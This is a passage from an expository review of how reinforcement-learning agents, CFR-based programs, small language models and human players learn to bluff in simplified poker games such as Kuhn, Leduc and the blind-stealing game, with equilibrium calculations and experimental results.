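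PQN cannot avoid being exploitable in Kuhn's game if it always takes the highest-valued action. Its fixed choices in the second seat give away at least 2/9 of a chip, so its average exploitability over both seats is at least 1/9, even if it plays the first seat perfectly. PPO doesn't have this limit because it can store any probability. Its oscillations must therefore come from how it learns.

Adding fictitious self-play improved both programs in Kuhn's game and in Leduc, but they still fell short of equilibrium in Leduc, where random play has an exploitability of 2.3736. By comparison, CFR+, which does not have to learn from samples of play, took no more than 340 rounds in Rawat's tests to first bring the combined exploitability of both seats in Kuhn's game below 0.01. Ordinary CFR took no more than 930.

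These results appear to disagree with those of Rudolph and colleagues, whose plain PPO usually beat NFSP. One possible reason is the entropy bonus, which may already damp the swings and leave averaging less to correct. The games also differ. Rudolph and colleagues point out that Leduc rewards precise play in a few recurring situations, while large games reward reasonable play in a vast number of situations that the program has never seen. Small games are therefore the harder test of whether a program bluffs at exactly the right rate.

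### When the opponent cannot call

A study of Q-learning in Kuhn poker shows that a program's bluffing can change completely when its opponent changes. In *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Kujur (2026) trained a Q-learning agent with a simple table of values for 20,000 hands. The agent played both seats and acted at random 15% of the time. In the first half of training, the first player lost an average of 0.041 chips per hand, close to the equilibrium loss of 0.056.

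Halfway through, Kujur removed the first player's option to bet. In this version of the game the same action also serves as a call, so the first player could only check and then fold to any bet. After about four hands of adjustment, the first player's average loss jumped to 0.926 chips per hand. The collapse therefore resulted from the rule change rather than arising spontaneously in self-play.

The best response to a player who always folds to a bet is to bet every card. With 15% random actions, the second player bets 92.5% of the time and wins one chip each time. In the other 7.5% of hands, both players check and break even on average. Under these rules, the first player should therefore lose 0.925 chips per hand.

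The second player now bluffs with nearly every jack, and every bluff works. An equilibrium second player would gain far less. It would bet all its kings and a third of its jacks, which make up 4/9 of its hands, and win one chip with each. It would lose one chip with each jack it checked, 2/9 of its hands, and break even with its queens. Its average gain would be 2/9, or 0.222, chips per hand. In Kujur's experiment, a fixed equilibrium opponent won between 0.221 and 0.228 chips per hand.

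The Q-learning agent had learned to bluff profitably, but at a rate that would not be safe under normal rules. When Kujur removed only the opening bet and still let the first player call later, that player lost just 0.065 chips per hand. The possibility of a call was enough to keep the second player from betting everything.

Even the agent's good score before the change doesn't prove that it bluffed correctly, because two agents can average nearly the value of the game while both play exploitable strategies. In the high-low game, if A bets half the time with Low and B calls half the time when facing a bet, A wins 3/8 of a chip per hand, close to the equilibrium value of 1/3. In Leduc, Kujur also measured exploitability, which was already 1.63 before the removal and rose only to 1.93 afterwards.

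### Learning to exploit bad bluffers

A program that adapts to its opponents may have good reason to depart from the equilibrium rate. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a PPO agent that reads a record of earlier hands against the same opponent. It practised against past versions of itself and against simple players with fixed faults, such as folding to almost everything or raising almost everything. The researchers then tested it against these players and others it had not faced in training.

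| Average winnings, big blinds per hand | Kuhn, familiar opponents | Kuhn, new opponents | Leduc, familiar opponents | Leduc, new opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaExploitem | 0.38 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| the same program without the record | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| an equilibrium strategy | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.53 |

The record at least doubled the program's winnings in every column. A program can learn little about an opponent from one hand of Kuhn's game, so without the record it did about as well as an equilibrium strategy, which is the same against every opponent.

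To exploit its opponents, a program must bluff more against a player who always folds and less against one who always calls. Murgoci and colleagues set out to teach this skill, and a single average bluffing rate would hide it.

The program also nearly broke even against an equilibrium opponent in Leduc. This is good evidence that it avoids serious mistakes but poor evidence about its bluffing rate, as two of the simple players in Kuhn's game show. The "nit" bets only the king and never bluffs, while the "maniac" bets every jack. Murgoci and colleagues calculated that equilibrium play earns exactly nothing against either, averaged over both seats, while a best response earns 0.25 chips per hand from each.

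Their paper does contain a benchmark for a more direct test. In the Leduc equilibrium they calculated, a player with a jack, the lowest card, bets 7% of the time when acting first and 30% of the time after the opponent checks. Comparing these rates with how often a trained program bets the jack in each position would show how close its bluffing is to the equilibrium.

### Bluffing in larger games

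The best-known poker programs, Pluribus and its predecessor Libratus, were trained with a version of CFR that samples hands instead of going through all of them. They therefore learned from regret calculations, which include the forgone payoffs that simple learners lack. Libratus played against one opponent at a time, and Pluribus bluffed a professional with a probably losing ace. Their success shows that machines can bluff experts profitably, but it is little evidence of what an agent would learn from its winnings alone.

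AlphaHoldem, the program on which Murgoci and colleagues based theirs, is more relevant to the question. It learned two-player Texas Hold'em by PPO, playing against its strongest past versions, and Murgoci and colleagues describe its play as comparable to that of programs based on CFR. In *BluffJAX*'s Hold'em tests, PPO and PQN with fictitious self-play usually failed to break even against ReBeL, a program that combines learning with a search through the rest of the hand, even though they had trained on twice as many samples as ReBeL.

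Players can also bluff in Stratego, where each player conceals the ranks of their pieces and can advance a weak piece as if it were strong. R-NaD, the regularized method that Rudolph and colleagues tested, comes from a 2022 Stratego program. Their survey of earlier work lists its Stratego results as based on matches or approximate exploitability, because the game is too large for an exact calculation. A program's bluffs can help it win such matches even if a perfect opponent could exploit how often it bluffs.

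### Language models trained on Kuhn's game

Language models can also learn poker by self-play. In *EpiAgent* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5-3B played both sides of a five-round version of Kuhn's game, with new cards in each round and a secret playing style assigned to each player. The model first guessed its opponent's style and then chose an action, and policy-gradient training improved the two steps in turn. Much of what it learned was to follow the rules. An illegal move ended the match and lost the player three points. Untrained models made such moves in 23% to 55% of matches, and trained models in fewer than 0.1%. In matches without illegal moves, EpiAgent averaged 0.042 points in the first seat, compared with −0.026 for a model trained without the guessing step. Replacing its guesses with random ones lowered its overall score against an untrained opponent from 0.181 to 0.049, so its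 play did depend on them. These scores show that the model adapted to other language models, but not how often it bluffed or whether a best-responding opponent could exploit it.

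## Do people learn to bluff at the equilibrium rate?

Roth and Erev designed their learning rule to describe people, so experiments in which people play small poker games can test it. If people learn this way, they should gradually adjust how often they bluff according to what has been winning them chips. Experimenters have found that people bluff less than the equilibrium rate in some of these games and more in others.

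### Too little bluffing and too much calling

*Randomization and Adaptive Learning in a Simplified Poker Game* (Rapoport, Erev and colleagues, 1997) studied 30 pairs of people playing three zero-sum poker games. As in the high-low game, one player had information that the other lacked. The informed players bluffed less often than the equilibrium requires, and the uninformed players called too often. Neither the group averages nor the individual players' choices fitted the equilibrium.

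The informed players had good reason to bluff less, because frequent calls make bluffs unprofitable. But when bluffs are rare, most calls run into strong cards, so the uninformed players should have folded more.

A dislike of risk would not explain the errors, even though the equilibrium in this comparison assumes that players care only about their average winnings. In the high-low game, calling is a gamble and folding is a certain loss. A caller who dislikes risk needs a better chance of catching a bluff, so the equilibrium bluffing rate goes up. Similarly, a bettor who dislikes risk bluffs only if the opponent folds more often, so the equilibrium calling rate goes down. Rapoport and colleagues found that players bluffed less and called more than they would at the original equilibrium.

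The Roth–Erev rule fit people's play better than equilibrium did. It followed the general trends in bluffing and calling over time and accounted for the effects of larger and smaller stakes. However, it worked only on the assumption that players learn from the hands in which they have a decision to make. If an uninformed player plans to call but the opponent never bets, a rule that reinforces complete plans would credit the result to the plan to call, although no call took place. The people in this experiment seem to have learned about each decision separately.

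The effect of stakes is evidence that Guazzini and Vilone's win-or-lose rule doesn't describe how people play, because the rule ignores stakes. In the high-low game, the rule also produces too much bluffing and too little calling, the opposite of what these players did.

### The blind-stealing game

Van Essen and Wooders (2013), in *Blind Stealing*, tested a game closer to the poker people play online. The players are called the small blind and the big blind, after the forced bets in Texas Hold'em. A player "steals the blinds" by betting a weak hand and making the opponent fold. The deck has four cards, one ace and three kings.

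1. The small blind puts in one chip and the big blind puts in two. Each gets one card.
2. The small blind either folds or bets three more chips.
3. After a bet, the big blind either folds or calls with two more chips.
4. After a call, an ace wins the pot of eight chips. Two kings split it, four chips each.

Both players should always play an ace. The unknowns are the probability *x* that the small blind bets with a king and the probability *q* that the big blind calls with a king.

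When the small blind holds a king, the big blind has the ace one time in three and another king two times in three. Compared with folding, a bet loses three chips to the ace, gains one chip if a king calls and gains three if a king folds. The average is

−1 + (2/3) × (3 − 2*q*) = 1 − 4*q*/3

which is zero when *q* = 3/4.

Suppose the big blind holds a king and faces a bet. The small blind was twice as likely to be dealt a king as the ace, so there are 2*x* bets with a king for every bet with the ace. Compared with folding, calling gains the big blind two chips against a king and loses two against the ace. Calling and folding are equally good when 4*x* − 2 = 0, so *x* = 1/2.

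At equilibrium, the small blind bets half of its kings, the big blind calls with three quarters of its kings, and the small blind wins an average of 1/8 of a chip per hand. If the small blind never bet a king, the big blind would fold every king to a bet, and the small blind would lose 1/4 of a chip per hand.

Betting a king is a slightly unusual bluff because two kings tie. But a king can never win a showdown. If the big blind always called, betting a king would lose 1/3 of a chip more on average than folding it, so the bet is worth making only if the big blind sometimes folds.

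### Too much bluffing

Van Essen and Wooders recruited 76 students. Of these, 34 played poker online and had more than four years of poker experience on average. The other 42, called "students" below, had no poker experience. Each person played up to 200 hands against one opponent from the same group, and the two switched seats after every hand. Both players started with 100 chips. At the end, a lottery awarded $50 to one of them, and each player's chance of winning was proportional to the chips they held. A player's chance of the prize therefore depended only on average winnings, so players had no reason to avoid risk.

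| | Equilibrium | Poker players | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Betting a king, all hands** | 50% | 65.6% | 69.0% |
| hands 1–100 | | 65.5% | 72.5% |
| hands 101–200 | | 65.7% | 65.3% |
| **Calling with a king, all hands** | 75% | 74.3% | 78.5% |
| hands 1–100 | | 73.3% | 79.9% |
| hands 101–200 | | 75.3% | 77.0% |

Both groups bluffed far too often. The poker players called at almost exactly the equilibrium rate, while the students called slightly too often. The students bet less in the second half, and by then the two groups' averages were statistically indistinguishable. Experience with real poker therefore gave the players a better start, but the students caught up after about 100 hands, though neither group came close to betting half its kings.

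Over-bluffing persisted partly because it cost so little. From the rules, the small blind's average winnings in chips per hand are

1/8 − (*x* − 1/2)(*q* − 3/4)

If the big blind calls three quarters of the time, the second bracket is zero, and the small blind wins 1/8 of a chip however often it bluffs. The poker players' opponents called at nearly this rate, so the poker players' extra bluffs lost nothing on average. The best response to the average poker player, calling every time, would have gained only 0.156 × 0.25 = 0.039 chips per hand. Over 100 hands as the big blind, that is about four chips, or about one dollar, since each chip was worth 25 cents in the lottery.

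It is harder to explain why the callers did not exploit the excess bluffing. When the small blind bets 65.6% of its kings, calling with a king gains an average of 0.27 chips over folding, so the big blind should call every time. But a single call gains or loses two chips. The average poker player called with a king 43 times in the match, and the average result of 43 such calls has a standard error of about 0.30 chips. A player who learned only from chips won and lost could easily have finished the match without finding out that calling was better.

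Counting the opponent's bets would have been more informative. The small blind bets 62.5% of all hands, including aces, at equilibrium and 74% at the poker players' rate. Over 100 hands, the standard error of this share is four to five percentage points, so an attentive opponent would usually have noticed the difference. The calling rates suggest that few players used this information fully.

### Averages that hide large differences

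The poker players' average calling rate of 74.3% was close to the equilibrium rate, but many individual players called much more or much less often. Van Essen and Wooders tested each person separately against the equilibrium rates, and the next table shows how many failed at the 5% level. If everyone had played the equilibrium strategy, only about two people in each group would have failed.

| | Poker players (of 34) | Students (of 42) |
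|---|---|---|
| betting a king, hands 1–100 | 18 | 30 |
| betting a king, hands 101–200 | 19 | 30 |
| calling with a king, hands 1–100 | 13 | 19 |
| calling with a king, hands 101–200 | 15 | 24 |

Nearly everyone who failed on betting in the first half bet too often. Among the poker players who failed on calling, some called too often and others too rarely, so their errors cancelled out in the average. The students' average improved over the match, but as many students failed on betting in the second half as in the first, and more failed on calling.

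Some people were also easy to predict. Three students bet every king and four called with every king, while only one poker player followed such a fixed rule. That player always called, which was the best response to an opponent who bluffed too often. Four students and two poker players always bet a king if they had folded the previous one, so an opponent who saw them fold would learn nothing about their card from their next bet. Otherwise, most players' choices looked reasonably random from hand to hand. A test for patterns in the order of choices flagged about a tenth of players in each seat, compared with 30% in an earlier experiment by O'Neill.

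van Honk, Will and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Testosterone Administration on Strategic Gambling in Poker Play*, found a different weakness behind a nearly perfect average. Twenty young women played a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's game with simultaneous bets, again with hands between 0 and 1. Both players bet either 30 points or 10, and a player who has bet low against a high bet may then call or fold. At equilibrium, a player bets high with every hand above 2/3 and with a random quarter of the rest. After taking a placebo, the women bet high with 25.9% of the weaker hands.

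However, Van Honk and colleagues count any high bet with a hand below 2/3 as a bluff, even one with a hand of 0.6, which beats most random hands. The women bluffed mainly with the better of these hands, and they bet high with hopeless hands, the clearest bluffs, less often than the average suggests. An opponent who knew this could gain by betting low with middling hands, since betting high would pit them against better ones.

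In a second session, the same women took testosterone. Their overall bluffing rate hardly changed, at 25.3%, but they bluffed less with hands below about 0.22 and called more often. Van Honk and colleagues suggest that testosterone makes people protect their reputation, which suffers when an opponent exposes a hopeless bluff. The experiment did not measure reputation directly, and 20 people is a small sample. If this explanation is right, bluffing depends partly on concern for reputation, which a learning rule based on chips leaves out.

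### Why the experiments disagree

Players bluffed too little in Rapoport and colleagues' experiment and too much in Van Essen and Wooders's. One likely reason is that the games differ. In the high-low game, a called bluff always loses. In the blind-stealing game, a called king loses only to the ace and otherwise ties, while a player who doesn't bet gives up the blind at once. Kings also make up three quarters of the cards, so a player who folded them all would rarely play. Someone with no sense of the correct rate might well bet more readily in this game, although at equilibrium players bet only half their kings.

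The framing of the game may have added to the difference. Van Essen and Wooders describe the earlier experiment as largely abstract, while their own used the ordinary language of Hold'em. They chose this language because skills often fail to carry over to the laboratory. One study had found that Spanish professional soccer players, who must be unpredictable when taking penalties, played an abstract game almost exactly as equilibrium theory predicts. Another study did not reproduce the result with American soccer players or poker professionals, and none of its soccer players volunteered that the game reminded them of penalties.

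Familiar language can evoke habits as well as skills. Sixteen of the poker players supplied records of their online games. Players who had voluntarily put money into ten percentage points more hands online than others tended to bet their kings about ten points more often in the experiment. The equilibrium strategy was the same for all of them, so these differences in style had no strategic basis. The estimate is rough because there were so few players, and in a more conservative test the correlation of 0.49 narrowly missed conventional statistical significance. Habits from online poker can't explain why the students, who had none, started out bluffing even more.

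Players in the blind-stealing game also got limited feedback, because they saw each other's cards only after a call. A small blind who folded a king never learned whether a bet would have worked, and a big blind who folded to a bet never learned whether it was a bluff. Players who began with a poor strategy therefore had little evidence against it.

### What reinforcement predicts in each case

A learner who favors actions that have won chips will bluff more when opponents call less often than the equilibrium rate, and call more when they bluff more often than the equilibrium rate. The prediction therefore depends on how often the players bluff and call at the start.

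| Compared with equilibrium | Bluffing should | Calling should |
|---|---|---|
| too much bluffing, too much calling | fall | rise |
| too little bluffing, too much calling | fall | fall |
| too little bluffing, too little calling | rise | fall |
| too much bluffing, too little calling | rise | rise |

The four rows are the stages of the cycle that the replicator dynamics produce. The students in the blind-stealing game began at the first stage, and the players in Rapoport and colleagues' experiment were, on average, at the second. Two groups that learned in the same way could therefore show opposite errors if observed at different stages. Reinforcement is compatible with both results, but average rates are a weak test of it, and changes over time are a better one.

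In the blind-stealing game, the changes only partly fit. The students' bluffing fell, as predicted, but their calling also fell, from 79.9% to 77.0%, when it should have risen. The size of the changes is a problem as well. Under the Roth–Erev rule, one decision changes the probability *p* of an action by an average of about

*p*(1 − *p*) × (advantage of the action) ÷ (sum of propensities)

The following estimate, which is not from Van Essen and Wooders, uses the students' average rates and Roth and Erev's starting strength of 10. It adds three chips to each of the small blind's results and two to each of the big blind's to keep propensities positive.

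| | Betting a king | Calling with a king |
|---|---|---|
| Students' average rate | 69.0% | 78.5% |
| Advantage over folding, in chips | −0.05 | +0.32 |
| Average effect of the first decision | −0.1 points | +0.5 points |
| Decisions per student | 76 | 58 |
| Predicted change over the match | about −1 point | about +6 points |
| Observed change between halves | −7.2 points | −2.9 points |

Later decisions have less effect because the propensities grow. A different starting strength would change both predictions, but callers should always move more than bettors because they had more to gain. The bettors actually moved more. It looks as if the students became more careful about putting chips into the pot, whichever seat they were in.

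This failure is not decisive, because the drop in calling could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08) and the averages combine 21 pairs who may have been at different stages of the cycle. A fairer test would follow each pair separately. The poker players fit the prediction better. They bluffed too much and called at about the right rate, so their calling should have risen while their bluffing stayed the same. Their bluffing did stay the same, and their calling rose by two points, though that rise could also be due to chance.

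The callers' behavior does rule out the simplest learning rules. Counting the blind, a big blind who calls with a king breaks even against another king and loses four chips to the ace, so the call never wins anything. Under either of Guazzini and Vilone's rules, which do not compare calling with folding, the big blind would gradually stop calling with kings. Real players kept calling about three quarters of the time for 200 hands, so they must have considered that folding loses two chips.

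### Errors and tastes as explanations

By the second half, both groups were betting about 65% of their kings and calling with about 75%. Van Essen and Wooders asked whether this could be another kind of stable point, in which people respond sensibly to each other but make mistakes or care about more than chips.

In the first model considered, quantal response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often but not always, and expect others to do the same. With the right amount of error, it predicts that players will bet too often. But the predicted betting rate never exceeds about 60%, and the predicted calling rate is always below 75%, so the model does not fit most of the pairs.

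The indifference principle rules out a more natural-seeming explanation, that the small blind enjoys betting. If so, the big blind must call more often to keep the small blind indifferent, but the equilibrium betting rate stays at one half. That rate rises only if something makes the big blind less willing to call. A special dislike of calling and then seeing an ace would have this effect, but it would have to be equivalent to losing an extra 0.6 chips, or 15 cents, which Van Essen and Wooders considered implausibly large.

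In the other experiment, bluffs were rare and calls were frequent. In a game like the high-low game, the equilibrium bluffing rate falls if callers enjoy catching bluffs, and the equilibrium calling rate rises if bluffers enjoy bluffing. Explaining both results by taste alone would therefore require the odd assumption that the players who seldom bluffed enjoyed bluffing. Slow learning from a poor starting point is a simpler explanation for both experiments, although it doesn't explain the starting points.

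### How well learning models predict people

One or two games chosen by an experimenter may favour one theory over another. Erev, Roth and colleagues (2007), in *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*, avoided this problem by generating 40 games at random. Each pair of players played one game 500 times. In each round, both players chose between two actions, and their choices determined each player's chance of winning four cents. The games had no hidden cards, but like small poker games they were constant-sum and had a single equilibrium in which both players randomise between their actions.

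People could stay far from equilibrium for a long time. In one of these games, the second player would choose the first action 85% of the time at equilibrium. Players actually chose it 45% of the time in the first 100 rounds and only 57% in the last 100.

Erev and colleagues scored each theory by how many other pairs one would have to watch playing a game before their average predicted a new pair as well as the theory did. Equilibrium scored less than one pair over the first 100 rounds and between one and two over the last 100. Simple reinforcement models, which track the average payoff from each action and ignore forgone payoffs, scored just over 37 pairs over the first 100 rounds and more than ten over the last 100. In those last 100 rounds, a version of fictitious play, which does use forgone payoffs, predicted better than reinforcement.

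Other evidence also suggests that people learn from forgone payoffs, though less than from real ones. Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in normal form games*, fitted a model in which one number sets the weight of forgone payoffs relative to real ones. With a weight of 0, the model is pure reinforcement learning, and with a weight of 1, it matches a form of fictitious play. Their estimates were generally around 0.5. The weight may matter less in poker, because players often can't see the forgone payoffs.

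It can also be hard to tell the two kinds of learning apart from how people play. *Reinforcement‐based vs. Belief‐based Learning Models in Experimental Asymmetric‐information Games* (Feltovich, 2000) compared them in games that, like poker, have several stages and give one player private information. Reinforcement and belief-based learning made similar predictions, with play clearly cycling around the equilibrium in both. An experimenter could separate them by having people play two versions of the blind-stealing game, revealing all cards after every hand in one and only after calls in the other. Pure reinforcement predicts the same play in both versions. If players use forgone payoffs, callers should discover over-bluffing sooner when they see every card.

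Another way to test reinforcement is to change what players believe about their opponent. In *Distributed Neural Activity Patterns during Human-to-Human Competition* (Piva, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), 20 pairs sat face to face and played a game with one hidden High or Low card. They played 40 hands against each other and 40 against a computer with a fixed strategy, and they knew which opponent they were facing. Players bet and folded at similar overall rates against both. But their choices were more strongly correlated with the opponent's previous move when the opponent was human (0.19) than when it was the computer (0.07).

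An agent that learns only from the chips it wins and loses cannot treat a person and a program differently if both produce the same results. But the two opponents in this experiment may have produced different results, because people adjust to each other and the program did not. A clean comparison would require every participant to face the same prepared sequence of moves, with half believing it came from a person.
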